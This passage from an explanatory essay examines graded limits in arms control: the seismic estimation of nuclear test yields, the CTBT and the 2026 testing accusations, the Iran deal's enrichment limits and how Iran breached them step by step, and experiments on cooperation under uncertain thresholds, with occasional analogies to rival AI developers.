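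The treaty's negotiators had expected some tests to exceed the limit, because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The two governments therefore agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. They did not say how large a "slight" breach could be.

### Where to set the alarm level

A factor-of-two uncertainty means that 95% of estimates fall between half and twice the true yield. Suppose that the errors are random, follow the usual bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and are as likely to be high as low. A lawful test of exactly 150 kilotons will then read above 150 half the time. Raising the alarm level reduces these false alarms but lets more real breaches through:

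| 95% of estimates within a factor of | Alarm level (kilotons) | 150-kiloton test raises alarm | 200-kiloton test raises alarm | 300-kiloton test raises alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 50% | 79% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 200 | 21% | 50% | 87% |
| 2 | 300 | 2.5% | 13% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 225 | 2.5% | 28% | 92% |
| 1.3 | 195 | 2.5% | 57.5% | Over 99.9% |

With the poorest measurements, an alarm level of 300 kilotons makes false alarms rare but detects a 200-kiloton test only about one time in eight. Better measurement reduces both false alarms and missed violations. If errors are within a factor of 1.3, an alarm level of 195 kilotons produces no more false alarms than before and detects the 200-kiloton test more than half the time.

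These three error factors come from the debate of the 1980s. American officials usually quoted a factor of 2 for Soviet tests. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that 1.5 or 1.6 was already possible if analysts combined several types of wave, and 1.3 if they could also calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. Combining types of wave reduced the error in Nevada, where the three methods had factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 separately but 1.33 together.

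The office compared the treaty to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where police ignore a radar reading of 58.7 but act on one above 65. It suggested that, by the same standard, an estimate of about 180 to 190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. This standard suits the more accurate instruments. A lawful 150-kiloton test would read above 185 kilotons about 6% of the time with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, but 28% of the time with a factor of two.

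### Repeated tests and shared bias

A Defense Department official told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might be as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening in three such tests was about 1 in 64,000. A country that cheated also could not control the direction of a random error, so its 300-kiloton test might be measured at 450.

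The office's figures overstate the difficulty of cheating, though, because a country that cheated needed only to stay below the alarm level. If that level was 300 kilotons, three 300-kiloton tests would all avoid raising an alarm one time in eight. The office accepted that a country might risk one or two tests slightly over the limit and explain them away as accidents. It advised negotiators to set the limit where slightly exceeding it would not allow an especially valuable kind of test.

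Repeated tests make cheating easier to detect but also produce more false alarms. With a factor-of-two uncertainty and an alarm level of 300 kilotons, a series of ten 200-kiloton tests has a 74% chance of setting off the alarm at least once, while ten lawful tests of 150 kilotons have a 22% chance. Judging the average of the series works better, because random errors tend to cancel out. For 25 tests of the same size, an alarm level of 172 kilotons for their average (taken on the logarithmic scale) keeps false alarms at 2.5% and detects a series of 200-kiloton tests 98% of the time.

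Averaging does not remove an error that all the readings share. If the site correction is too small by 0.1, as in the earlier illustration, the estimates for 25 lawful tests of 150 kilotons will average about 204 kilotons and almost certainly set off the alarm. If it is too large by 0.1, the estimates for 25 tests of 200 kilotons will average about 147, and the tests will pass. More data would then make analysts more confident of the wrong answer. This was a serious problem in practice because most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields came from the correction, not random scatter.

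### On-site measurement and ratification

Calibration required the Soviet Union's help. The Reagan administration wanted to go further and measure every Soviet test above 50 kilotons at the test site, using a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how fast the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, which shortens the cable more quickly.

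The claimed error for CORRTEX was a factor of 1.3, the same as for seismic measurement at a calibrated site. CORRTEX depended on a careful survey of the hole, because a mistake of one metre in the distance could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. It also required foreign technicians at each test and could not detect a secret test somewhere else. The Office of Technology Assessment favoured using CORRTEX once or twice to calibrate the site and relying on seismometers after that.

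The choice of method became part of the dispute over ratification. In 1974 American officials had considered an uncertainty of a factor of two good enough, but by 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3. Many people suspected that it had chosen this standard because CORRTEX could meet it. The administration also opposed further limits on testing, so its doubts about verification may not have been purely technical. The delay in ratification made verification harder, because the 1974 treaty required the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of past explosions for calibration only after they had ratified it. The Senate was therefore holding up the treaty partly for lack of information that the treaty would have provided. But even after ratification, the Americans would have had no independent check on the yields that the Soviet Union reported.

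To settle the matter, the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, in which each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekström used seismic waves alone to calculate a yield of 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion on 14 September. This was very close to the on-site measurements and supported the view that earlier Soviet tests had kept to the limit. The explosion tested the disputed site correction directly, though it could not prove that every earlier estimate was right.

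New verification rules followed in June 1990 and, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, provided for both seismic and on-site measurement. The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, which van der Vink and Paine describe as the end of nearly a decade of debate. The treaty took effect on 11 December, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, according to Panamericana's *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*, so the Americans gained the legal right to use the better measurement methods they had demanded for years only after Soviet testing had ended.

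### Zero as a limit

The Office of Technology Assessment had suggested lowering the limit in stages. The two countries could start at 10 kilotons, which nearly all experts thought they could monitor, and build a monitoring network designed for a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons. They would then lower the limit as they learned how well the network worked. This plan took advantage of yield being a matter of degree, but the countries would have had to agree on a new number at every stage.

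The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set the limit at zero, banning "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Zero is a natural focal point, like "no gas" in Schelling's example. The treaty has 188 signatures, and *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that no state is openly violating it. But it has never formally taken effect because it still lacks nine of the ratifications it requires, including those of the United States, China, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification.

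Choosing zero did not end arguments about where the limit lies, because the treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. Weapons laboratories carry out experiments that compress nuclear material with ordinary explosives and release little or no nuclear energy, and governments have disputed whether the smallest of these count. According to the Arms Control Association, the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all now understand the ban to cover any "supercritical" test, meaning one that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. This understanding allows "subcritical" tests, in which the chain reaction dies out. The distinction is clear in physics, but seismometers cannot detect it from a distance.

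The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT (half a kiloton) or more, according to a 6 February statement by the treaty's organization, the CTBTO (2026). This is a large improvement on the 1980s, but smaller explosions may still go undetected. A country can also make larger tests harder to detect by "decoupling", which means exploding the device in a large cavity to muffle the waves. According to a 2012 study cited in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this can reduce the apparent yield in rock by a factor of 20 to 40, but a tester could not be sure how much muffling it would get. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections to settle doubtful cases, but only once it is in force.

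Whether the gap matters depends on what a country can learn from tests that small. According to the Arms Control Association's account of the study, tests below 100 tons could help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could improve more advanced designs. So testing may become dangerous at a yield above zero but below the level at which the network can reliably detect a muffled test.

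### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the US military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the military, tests warheads. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missiles, and later statements by officials did not clarify which he meant.

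On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also accused China of using decoupling to hide its tests, and repeated an earlier American charge that Russia had conducted supercritical tests (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). China called the accusation "entirely unfounded", and Russia has denied testing.

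The public American evidence comes from a seismic station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site. Christopher Yeaw, another State Department official, said that it had recorded a single explosion of magnitude 2.75, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). China's known tests in the 1990s had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The CTBTO (2026) reported, in a second statement on 17 February, that its network had picked up two events 12 seconds apart, both far too small for it to identify as a nuclear test. The seismic data cannot confirm or rule out the alleged test. The United States may have other intelligence, but Yeaw declined to answer when NPR asked about this, according to its *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

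Yeaw argued that the United States would be at an intolerable disadvantage if it kept to "zero means zero" while rivals ran tests it could not detect. When asked what testing on an equal basis would mean, Yeaw ruled out a return to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere and pointed to the hundreds of tons that China had allegedly prepared for, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест* (2026). This resembles the developer in the earlier example who matches a rival's breach. Matching may be proportionate, but here it would replace zero with "hundreds of tons", a limit with no obvious stopping point, in response to a breach that nobody has independently confirmed. Russia has said it would respond in kind to any test by another power. In November 2026 its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be too optimistic to rule out a return to testing,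 Panamericana reports.

The United States is also trying to detect smaller tests. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve how well it recognises decoupled explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). China tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nur, so American analysts may again have to work out how far measurements from Nevada apply to a site they cannot visit.

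## The Iran nuclear deal: limits on uranium enrichment

In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit its production of enriched uranium, which can fuel a power station or, if enriched far enough, be used in a bomb. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift economic sanctions. American negotiators first decided that Iran should need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, then looked for limits that would have this effect.

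Countries approach a nuclear weapon by degrees. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes the capacity to build one as a spectrum, from mining uranium to having large-scale enrichment, expertise in explosives and suitable missiles. The deal kept Iran partway along this spectrum. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran moved further along in steps, and nobody bombed its enrichment plants until 2025.

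### Why 20% is most of the way to 90%

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. To enrich uranium, Iran turns it into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges that separate the two by weight. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235, and weapons need about 90%.

Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235 and the other 993 are uranium-238. Enriching it to 20% uranium-235 means removing 965 of the uranium-238 atoms, and going from there to 90% means removing only 27 more.

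Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns a mass F of feed into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, and that the fractions of uranium-235 in them are f, p and w. Then

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)). If the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235, making 1 kg of 90% uranium takes 218 kg of natural uranium and 193 SWU. A plant that paused at 20% on the way would have 4.55 kg of uranium and would already have done 174 SWU, or 90% of the work.

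The next table applies the formula to one bomb, taken as 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. It assumes a plant that does 5,000 SWU a year, roughly what the deal allowed, and enough uranium at the starting enrichment level.

| Starting level | Share of the work already done | Work left (SWU) | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 0% | 4,820 | 11.6 months |
| 3.67% | 64% | 1,730 | 4.1 months |
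| 4.5% | 69% | 1,500 | 3.6 months |
| 20% | 90% | 460 | 1.1 months |
| 60% | 98% | 110 | 8 days |

Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine times as much work as enriching it from 20% to 90%. At the 3.67% limit, nearly two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90% is already done.

### Working back from one year

A country's breakout time is the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials put Iran's at about two months. John Kerry, the secretary of state, promised to extend it to at least a year, according to *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), a critical essay from the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department adviser, had suggested a minimum of 6 to 12 months, according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks*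 (2014).

There was no physical reason to choose one year. Gary Samore, formerly President Barack Obama's arms control coordinator, said a one-year figure was what the administration needed "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". FPRI noted that bombing the enrichment plants would take only a few weeks. Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, likewise saw little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months, given that the United States was able to strike. More time would help mainly if diplomacy or sanctions could stop a breakout already under way, which FPRI doubted.

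Once negotiators had a target, they could trade one quantity against another. The United States first proposed a limit of 1,500 centrifuges, but Iran insisted on keeping several thousand. More centrifuges shorten breakout time, while a smaller stockpile of enriched uranium lengthens it. FPRI quotes one calculation that gave a breakout time of a year for 6,000 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium. Scientists at American nuclear laboratories tested such combinations for the negotiators, according to the Department of Energy.

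The E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA, set the final limits. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of it as uranium hexafluoride. Over the same period, it could not enrich any uranium at Fordow, a plant deep underground. For 10 years, it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type, the IR-1.

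*Coming Up Short*, by the blogger strategicsimplicity, uses a simple model to show why Iran would need about a year under these limits to make enough 90% enriched uranium for a bomb. Iran starts with 300 kg of 3.67% enriched uranium and the capacity to do 5,000 SWU of enrichment a year, and installs about 340 more IR-1 centrifuges each month. After seven months it has 1,000 kg, enough for a bomb if it enriches quickly and wastefully. Enriching this to 90% takes almost two more months, and rearranging the centrifuges takes much of the rest of the year.

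Other assumptions give estimates shorter than one year. The Washington Institute took an Iranian official's figure for the output of an IR-1 and got seven or eight months. A critic at the Belfer Center assumed that a bomb needs only 13 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which cut the estimate to six months before any other adjustment. Breakout time also leaves out the work of building a weapon, which would take several months or longer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*. The association also thought Iran was very unlikely to break out to make a single untested bomb. The one-year figure was useful for comparing packages of limits but much less reliable for forecasting when Iran could have a weapon.

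### Why one limit was not enough

Breakout time depends on how much uranium a country has, how enriched it is and how fast the country can enrich it further. Leaving any of these free would have undone the limits on the others:

- **No limit on the stockpile.** With 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium in store, Iran would have needed only about 1,000 SWU more, or 2.4 months' work at 5,000 SWU a year.
- **No limit on the enrichment level.** The permitted 300 kg of gas contains 203 kg of uranium. At 20%, this would be more than enough for a bomb, with about a month's work left.
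- **No limit on the number of centrifuges.** With 13 times as much capacity, Iran could have broken out in four weeks from a 300 kg stockpile, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*
- **No limit on the type of centrifuge.** An IR-1 does roughly 1 SWU a year and Iran's newer machines about 6. With 5,060 of the newer ones, Iran could have gone from natural uranium to a bomb's worth of 90% in about two months.

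Some packages were easier to cheat on than others with the same breakout time. FPRI preferred a tight limit on centrifuges to a tight limit on the stockpile, because running centrifuges keep adding to the stockpile. To stay under a stockpile limit, Iran would have to keep shipping uranium abroad or diluting it, so it could exceed the limit just by stopping. It might blame an accident at a plant, and FPRI expected nobody to go to war over inaction. To exceed a centrifuge limit, Iran would have to install more centrifuges, which is harder to explain away.

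### What inspectors measured

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, checked from inside Iran's plants that the country kept to the limits. It used instruments on the pipes to measure the enrichment level continuously and put electronic seals on the centrifuges in storage. Inspectors could visit Natanz, the main enrichment plant, every day. They also tracked uranium ore and the manufacture of centrifuge rotors, to make a secret plant harder to supply. If they suspected an undeclared site, a dispute over access could last up to 24 days.

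These measurements were far more precise than the seismic estimates of Soviet tests. On 1 July 2019, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2019) reported that Iran had 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, about 1% over the limit of 202.8 kg (the uranium in 300 kg of gas). The total included 6.2 kg in scrap, without which Iran would have been under the limit, so rules about what to count still mattered.

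The penalties were much less finely graded. A country that believed another was breaking the deal could start a dispute process lasting about five weeks and then complain to the UN Security Council. Unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep sanctions lifted, all the old UN sanctions would return. This "snapback" prevented Russia or China from protecting Iran with a veto, which would only block the resolution keeping sanctions off. But Iran had said it would treat the return of even some sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The complaint had to concern "significant non-performance", and the deal did not say how large a breach was significant.

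### Out of the deal one step at a time

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. A year later, President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would stop observing the stockpile limit. He said it would also exceed the enrichment limit after 60 days unless the remaining parties delivered sanctions relief, according to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*.

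Iran breached the stockpile limit on 1 July 2019. A week later the IAEA confirmed enrichment above the 3.67% limit, and Iran put the level at about 4.5%. The Saudi Gazette reported that by late August the stockpile had reached 241.6 kg and Iran was saying it would breach the limits one by one. The two breaches had shortened breakout time by only about half a month, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis*. The European parties objected but did not restore sanctions.

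In September Iran began enriching with more advanced centrifuges. On 7 November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, and on 27 November France raised the possibility of starting the dispute process, according to a timeline carried by SpaceWar. On 5 January 2020 Iran stopped observing the limit on centrifuge numbers. Britain, France and Germany then started the dispute process, but Iran threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if they referred it to the Security Council, and they did not refer it. USIP's *Iran and the NPT* dates the threat to 20 January. By March the stockpile had passed 1,000 kg, according to Atomic Archive, so Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for a bomb eight months after exceeding the stockpile limit by 2.2 kg.

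Iran then took larger steps. In January 2021 it began enriching to 20% at Fordow, and the EU warned of a "considerable departure" from the deal, according to SpaceWar's *The unravelling of the Iran nuclear deal*. In February Iran stopped the extra monitoring that the deal required. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60%. Between April and June, the other parties held six rounds of talks to revive the deal, without success. Iran went on enriching uranium to 60% for four years.

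### Strikes, sanctions and lost inspections

In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran could probably make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in less than a week, according to Legis1. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the attack, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days.

The Europeans started the snapback that August, and UN sanctions returned in late September. This was more than six years after the first breach and three weeks before the power to restore the sanctions expired. Russia and China rejected the snapback.

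On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. Some members of Congress asked why the attack was necessary, since Trump had said that the 2025 strikes "completely and totally obliterated" the main enrichment sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026). A ceasefire followed in April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). Talks on a final agreement missed their August deadline. At the start of December they were still deadlocked, and American ships were blockading Iranian ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

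Inspectors can now visit only the Bushehr power station. In its last estimate, for June 2025, the IAEA put Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. The agency does not know how much remains or where it is. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move closer to a weapon.

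### Did gradual breaches defeat enforcement?

The early breaches fit the theory well. Each did little harm, like the developer's move from a speed of 1 to 1.1, while the main penalty would probably have ended the deal. Tolerating the loss of half a month of breakout time was reasonable if the alternative was losing all the limits and inspections. But the losses added up, and breakout time fell from about a year to less than a week. FPRI had also been right about which limit was easiest to breach, although Iran announced its breach and did not need to fake an accident.

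Inspectors detected the breaches, usually within days, as defenders of the deal can point out. Better instruments would therefore not have saved the deal, because the other parties already knew what Iran was doing but could not agree on a response worth its drawbacks.

The eventual use of force is weaker evidence that enforcement worked. The deal was meant to give other countries a year to respond to a breakout, but they no longer had that much time when the strikes came. The bombing damaged the plants, but it also left the 60% uranium unaccounted for and led to inspectors losing access. Fear of an attack may still have helped to keep Iran from enriching to 90%. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), American intelligence judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. If so, the conspicuous line at "weapon-grade" held for four years after the lower limits had failed,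 even though 60% uranium has already had 98% of the enrichment work needed to reach that level.

The case is also a poor test of gradual cheating, because the United States broke with the deal first. It had already reimposed its sanctions, so it had less left to threaten, and Iran presented its breaches as a measured, reversible response. *Exploiting America's Declining Pressure* (2024), from the American think tank FDD, blames the breaches on weakening American pressure. Iran did move to 20% and 60% enrichment after Joe Biden won the 2020 election on a promise to return to the deal, but it took its first five steps away from the deal while Trump's sanctions were in force.

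The breaches gave Iran skills that a new agreement cannot remove. In 2025 it was installing about six groups of advanced centrifuges a month. With that ability, strategicsimplicity calculates, the 2015 limits would now give a breakout time of only four to five months. Even a ban on all centrifuges and all enriched uranium would give only six or seven months. These estimates assume that Iran can still obtain centrifuges as quickly as before the strikes, which nobody outside Iran can check. If that is true, negotiators who want a full year's warning will have to restrict something else, such as centrifuge manufacturing, which the IAEA largely stopped monitoring in 2021.

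## Experiments on partial cooperation and uncertain danger lines

Experimenters can change one rule of a game and run it again, which is impossible with a real treaty such as the Iran deal. Several have used games to test whether people hold back more readily when they know where the danger line is. Most of this work was about climate change, and most of the players were students playing for small sums.

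### A shared loss at a known or unknown line

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group, paying €0.10 each for the first ten and €1 each for the rest. Every chip contributed earned each group member €0.05. But if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

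Without the €15 loss, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns only €0.05, although it earns the group €0.50. The loss changes the incentives if everyone knows that the line is at 150. A student who expects the other nine to contribute 135 chips can supply the last 15 for €6, get €0.75 back and avoid losing €15. Everyone contributing 15 is therefore an equilibrium, but everyone contributing nothing is one too, which makes this a coordination problem like the stag hunt. Barrett worked out the theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* and wrote that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

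Now suppose the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student. Together with the €0.05 return, this means an expensive chip earns its buyer €0.20 but costs €1. It earns the ten students €2 in total, so the group would do best to contribute 200 chips, but each student would do better to let the others buy the expensive ones. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, and the theory predicts that nobody will contribute anything.

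Uncertainty about how bad the loss will be should not have this effect. A loss of between €10 and €20 still averages €15, and the whole loss still depends on reaching 150. Barrett and Dannenberg tested each kind of uncertainty separately and then both together, with ten groups in each version:

| Line (chips) | Loss per student | Average proposal for the group | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss |
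|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the line was uncertain, students proposed more but contributed about half as much as when it was known. Only four of these 20 groups had any chance of escaping the loss, and the highest chance was 20%. Two groups failed with a known line, each because one student bought far fewer chips than pledged, and a group that aims exactly at the line has no margin for such a shortfall.

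The students cooperated somewhat more than the theory predicted. With an uncertain line, about 30% contributed nothing, but slightly more contributed exactly ten chips, all of their cheap ones. This partial cooperation did nothing to prevent the €15 loss, because even if all ten students had given ten chips, the group would only have reached 100, the bottom of the range in which the line could fall.

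### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

The theory also predicts how much uncertainty a group can stand. An expensive chip is worth buying if the loss divided by the width of the range, plus the €0.05 return, is at least €1. The range can therefore be no wider than

15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with another 300 students and three narrower ranges. The first and last rows below are from the earlier experiment.

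| Range for the line | Width | Average group contribution | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

As the theory predicted, cooperation broke down when the range for the danger line widened from 145–155 to 140–160. With the narrower range, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding it. With the wider range, no group reached even 140, so all ten were certain to suffer the loss.

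The figure of 15.8 applies only to these stakes. By the same formula, a loss of €95 or more would make cooperation worthwhile even if the danger line could be anywhere from 100 to 200. Some governments may think the possible loss from AI is enormous compared with what they would give up by slowing down, so they could have reason to hold back without knowing exactly where the danger line is. But the students knew that the line was between 100 and 200, and nobody can put comparable bounds on the danger line for AI.

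### Replications and contrary results

Uncertainty about the line reduces contributions even when groups play over several rounds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011), groups of six played for ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the line, its members lost 90% of the money they had left. When players knew that the line was at €120, all ten groups reached it, seven of them exactly. When the line could be anywhere from €0 to €240 and players knew the odds, four groups out of 20 contributed at least €120. When players did not know the odds either, one group out of 20 did.

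Early contributions mattered more when the danger line was very uncertain. One group that did not know the odds gave €6 in the first round and contributed €26 in total, the lowest amount in the experiment. Another group that did not know the odds gave €14 in the first round and contributed €118 in total. Groups that shared the burden equally also tended to contribute more.

Comparing groups at €120 somewhat exaggerates the harm done by uncertainty, because if every possible line was equally likely, the best total for the group was only €100. To be sure of avoiding a line that might be at €240, players would have had to give up all their money.

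Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated this game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Nine in ten groups reached a known line of $120, while only three in ten contributed that much when the line could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Some groups learned a narrower range halfway through the game. Narrowing it to $84–156 made little difference, with four in ten groups reaching $120. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised this to seven in ten. With so few groups, the rise from three to seven could be chance, but contributions in the second half of the game did rise significantly. Only two of the ten groups with the narrowest range contributed the $132 ($22 each) that would have guaranteed their safety.

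An uncertain danger line is still better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups facing an uncertain line cooperated more than groups facing only gradual harm. They also describe an experiment in which groups had to meet an intermediate target halfway through. Having the intermediate target modestly raised their chances of meeting the final one, which gives some support for staged limits.

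Other experiments have found that uncertainty can help. According to Dannenberg and colleagues, one found that it could raise cooperation when the stakes were high enough, which fits the formula above. Another found that it helped when the line was likely to be high, and a third found that moderate uncertainty helped. A player may then contribute extra in case the line turns out to be higher than expected.

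The best-known worry about such experiments is that students may not behave like people who depend on a shared resource. Rocha, Schill and colleagues therefore ran a fishing game with 256 fishers in Colombia, reported in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (2020). Groups of four, who could talk to one another, shared a stock of 50 fish. In some versions, if the stock fell below 28, a climate event might sharply slow its recovery. The fishers took fewer fish when they faced this threat, and they kept cooperating even when they did not know how likely the event was. But they always knew the line was at 28 and were unsure only whether crossing it would matter, so the result does not contradict Barrett and Dannenberg, whose students also cooperated when only the size of the loss was uncertain.

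### Building trust by degrees

Players in all these games could contribute by degrees, but none of the experiments had a version with only two options for comparison. Biologists have used simulations to study what partial cooperation adds. *Development of cooperative relationships through increasing investment* (Roberts and Sherratt, 1998) found that cooperation could emerge through a strategy called "raise the stakes". A player using it starts with a very small investment in its partner and increases it only if the partner matches or exceeds it.

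The earlier worked example of two AI developers shows why a small slowdown is attractive. If both are racing at a speed of 2 and one drops to 1, its payoff falls from 0 to −1 until the other responds. If it drops only to 1.9, its payoff falls to −0.01, and if the other matches it, each gets 0.19. A developer can therefore test its rival's intentions while risking a hundredth of what it would lose by dropping to 1.

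Later models were less encouraging. Other biologists replied in 1999 that raise-the-stakes would evolve into a defector. Le and Boyd (2007), in *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that a generous strategy could get the highest possible payoff against its own kind, but that uncooperative strategies could always invade eventually. The result ranged from a stable mixture of strategies to the complete collapse of cooperation, depending on how far new strategies differed from old ones. André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, concluded that only exact reciprocity was stable in the long run.

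Much of the disagreement comes from which strategies the modellers allow. Roberts and Sherratt had several simple strategies compete, including some that cheated. Le and Boyd let new strategies arise by mutation. Cooperation therefore had to withstand a continuing supply of variants, some only slightly less cooperative than the rest, which is the same problem that small breaches pose.

Le and Boyd found that cooperation was harder to start and to maintain when each extra unit of help reduced the helper's payoff by more than the one before. This seems to conflict with the worked example, where restraint also brings growing losses and the first step is easier because its loss is small. The two can be reconciled because a cooperative strategy in an evolutionary model spreads only if it scores better than the defectors around it, whereas a government can plan ahead and accept a small loss today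 in the hope of a deal next year.

People seem to build trust gradually. In the experiment *The development of cooperative relationships*, players chose how much money to give a partner, and the experimenters doubled each gift. Players gave more over successive rounds and closely matched changes in what their partners gave. The published summary doesn't mention an all-or-nothing version for comparison, so it is unclear whether having many options made players more cooperative.

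Laboratory evidence is stronger on the effect of how quickly players can respond. *A Continuous Dilemma* reports on 60-second prisoner's dilemmas. When players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, both usually cooperated about 90% of the time. When they could act only eight times, cooperation was less than half as common, and when they could act only once, it almost vanished. Defecting gains a player little if the rival can respond at once, but AI developers may not learn for months that a rival has broken an agreement. The players also had only two options, so they could not choose a degree of cooperation at any given moment.

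### A race between safe and unsafe development

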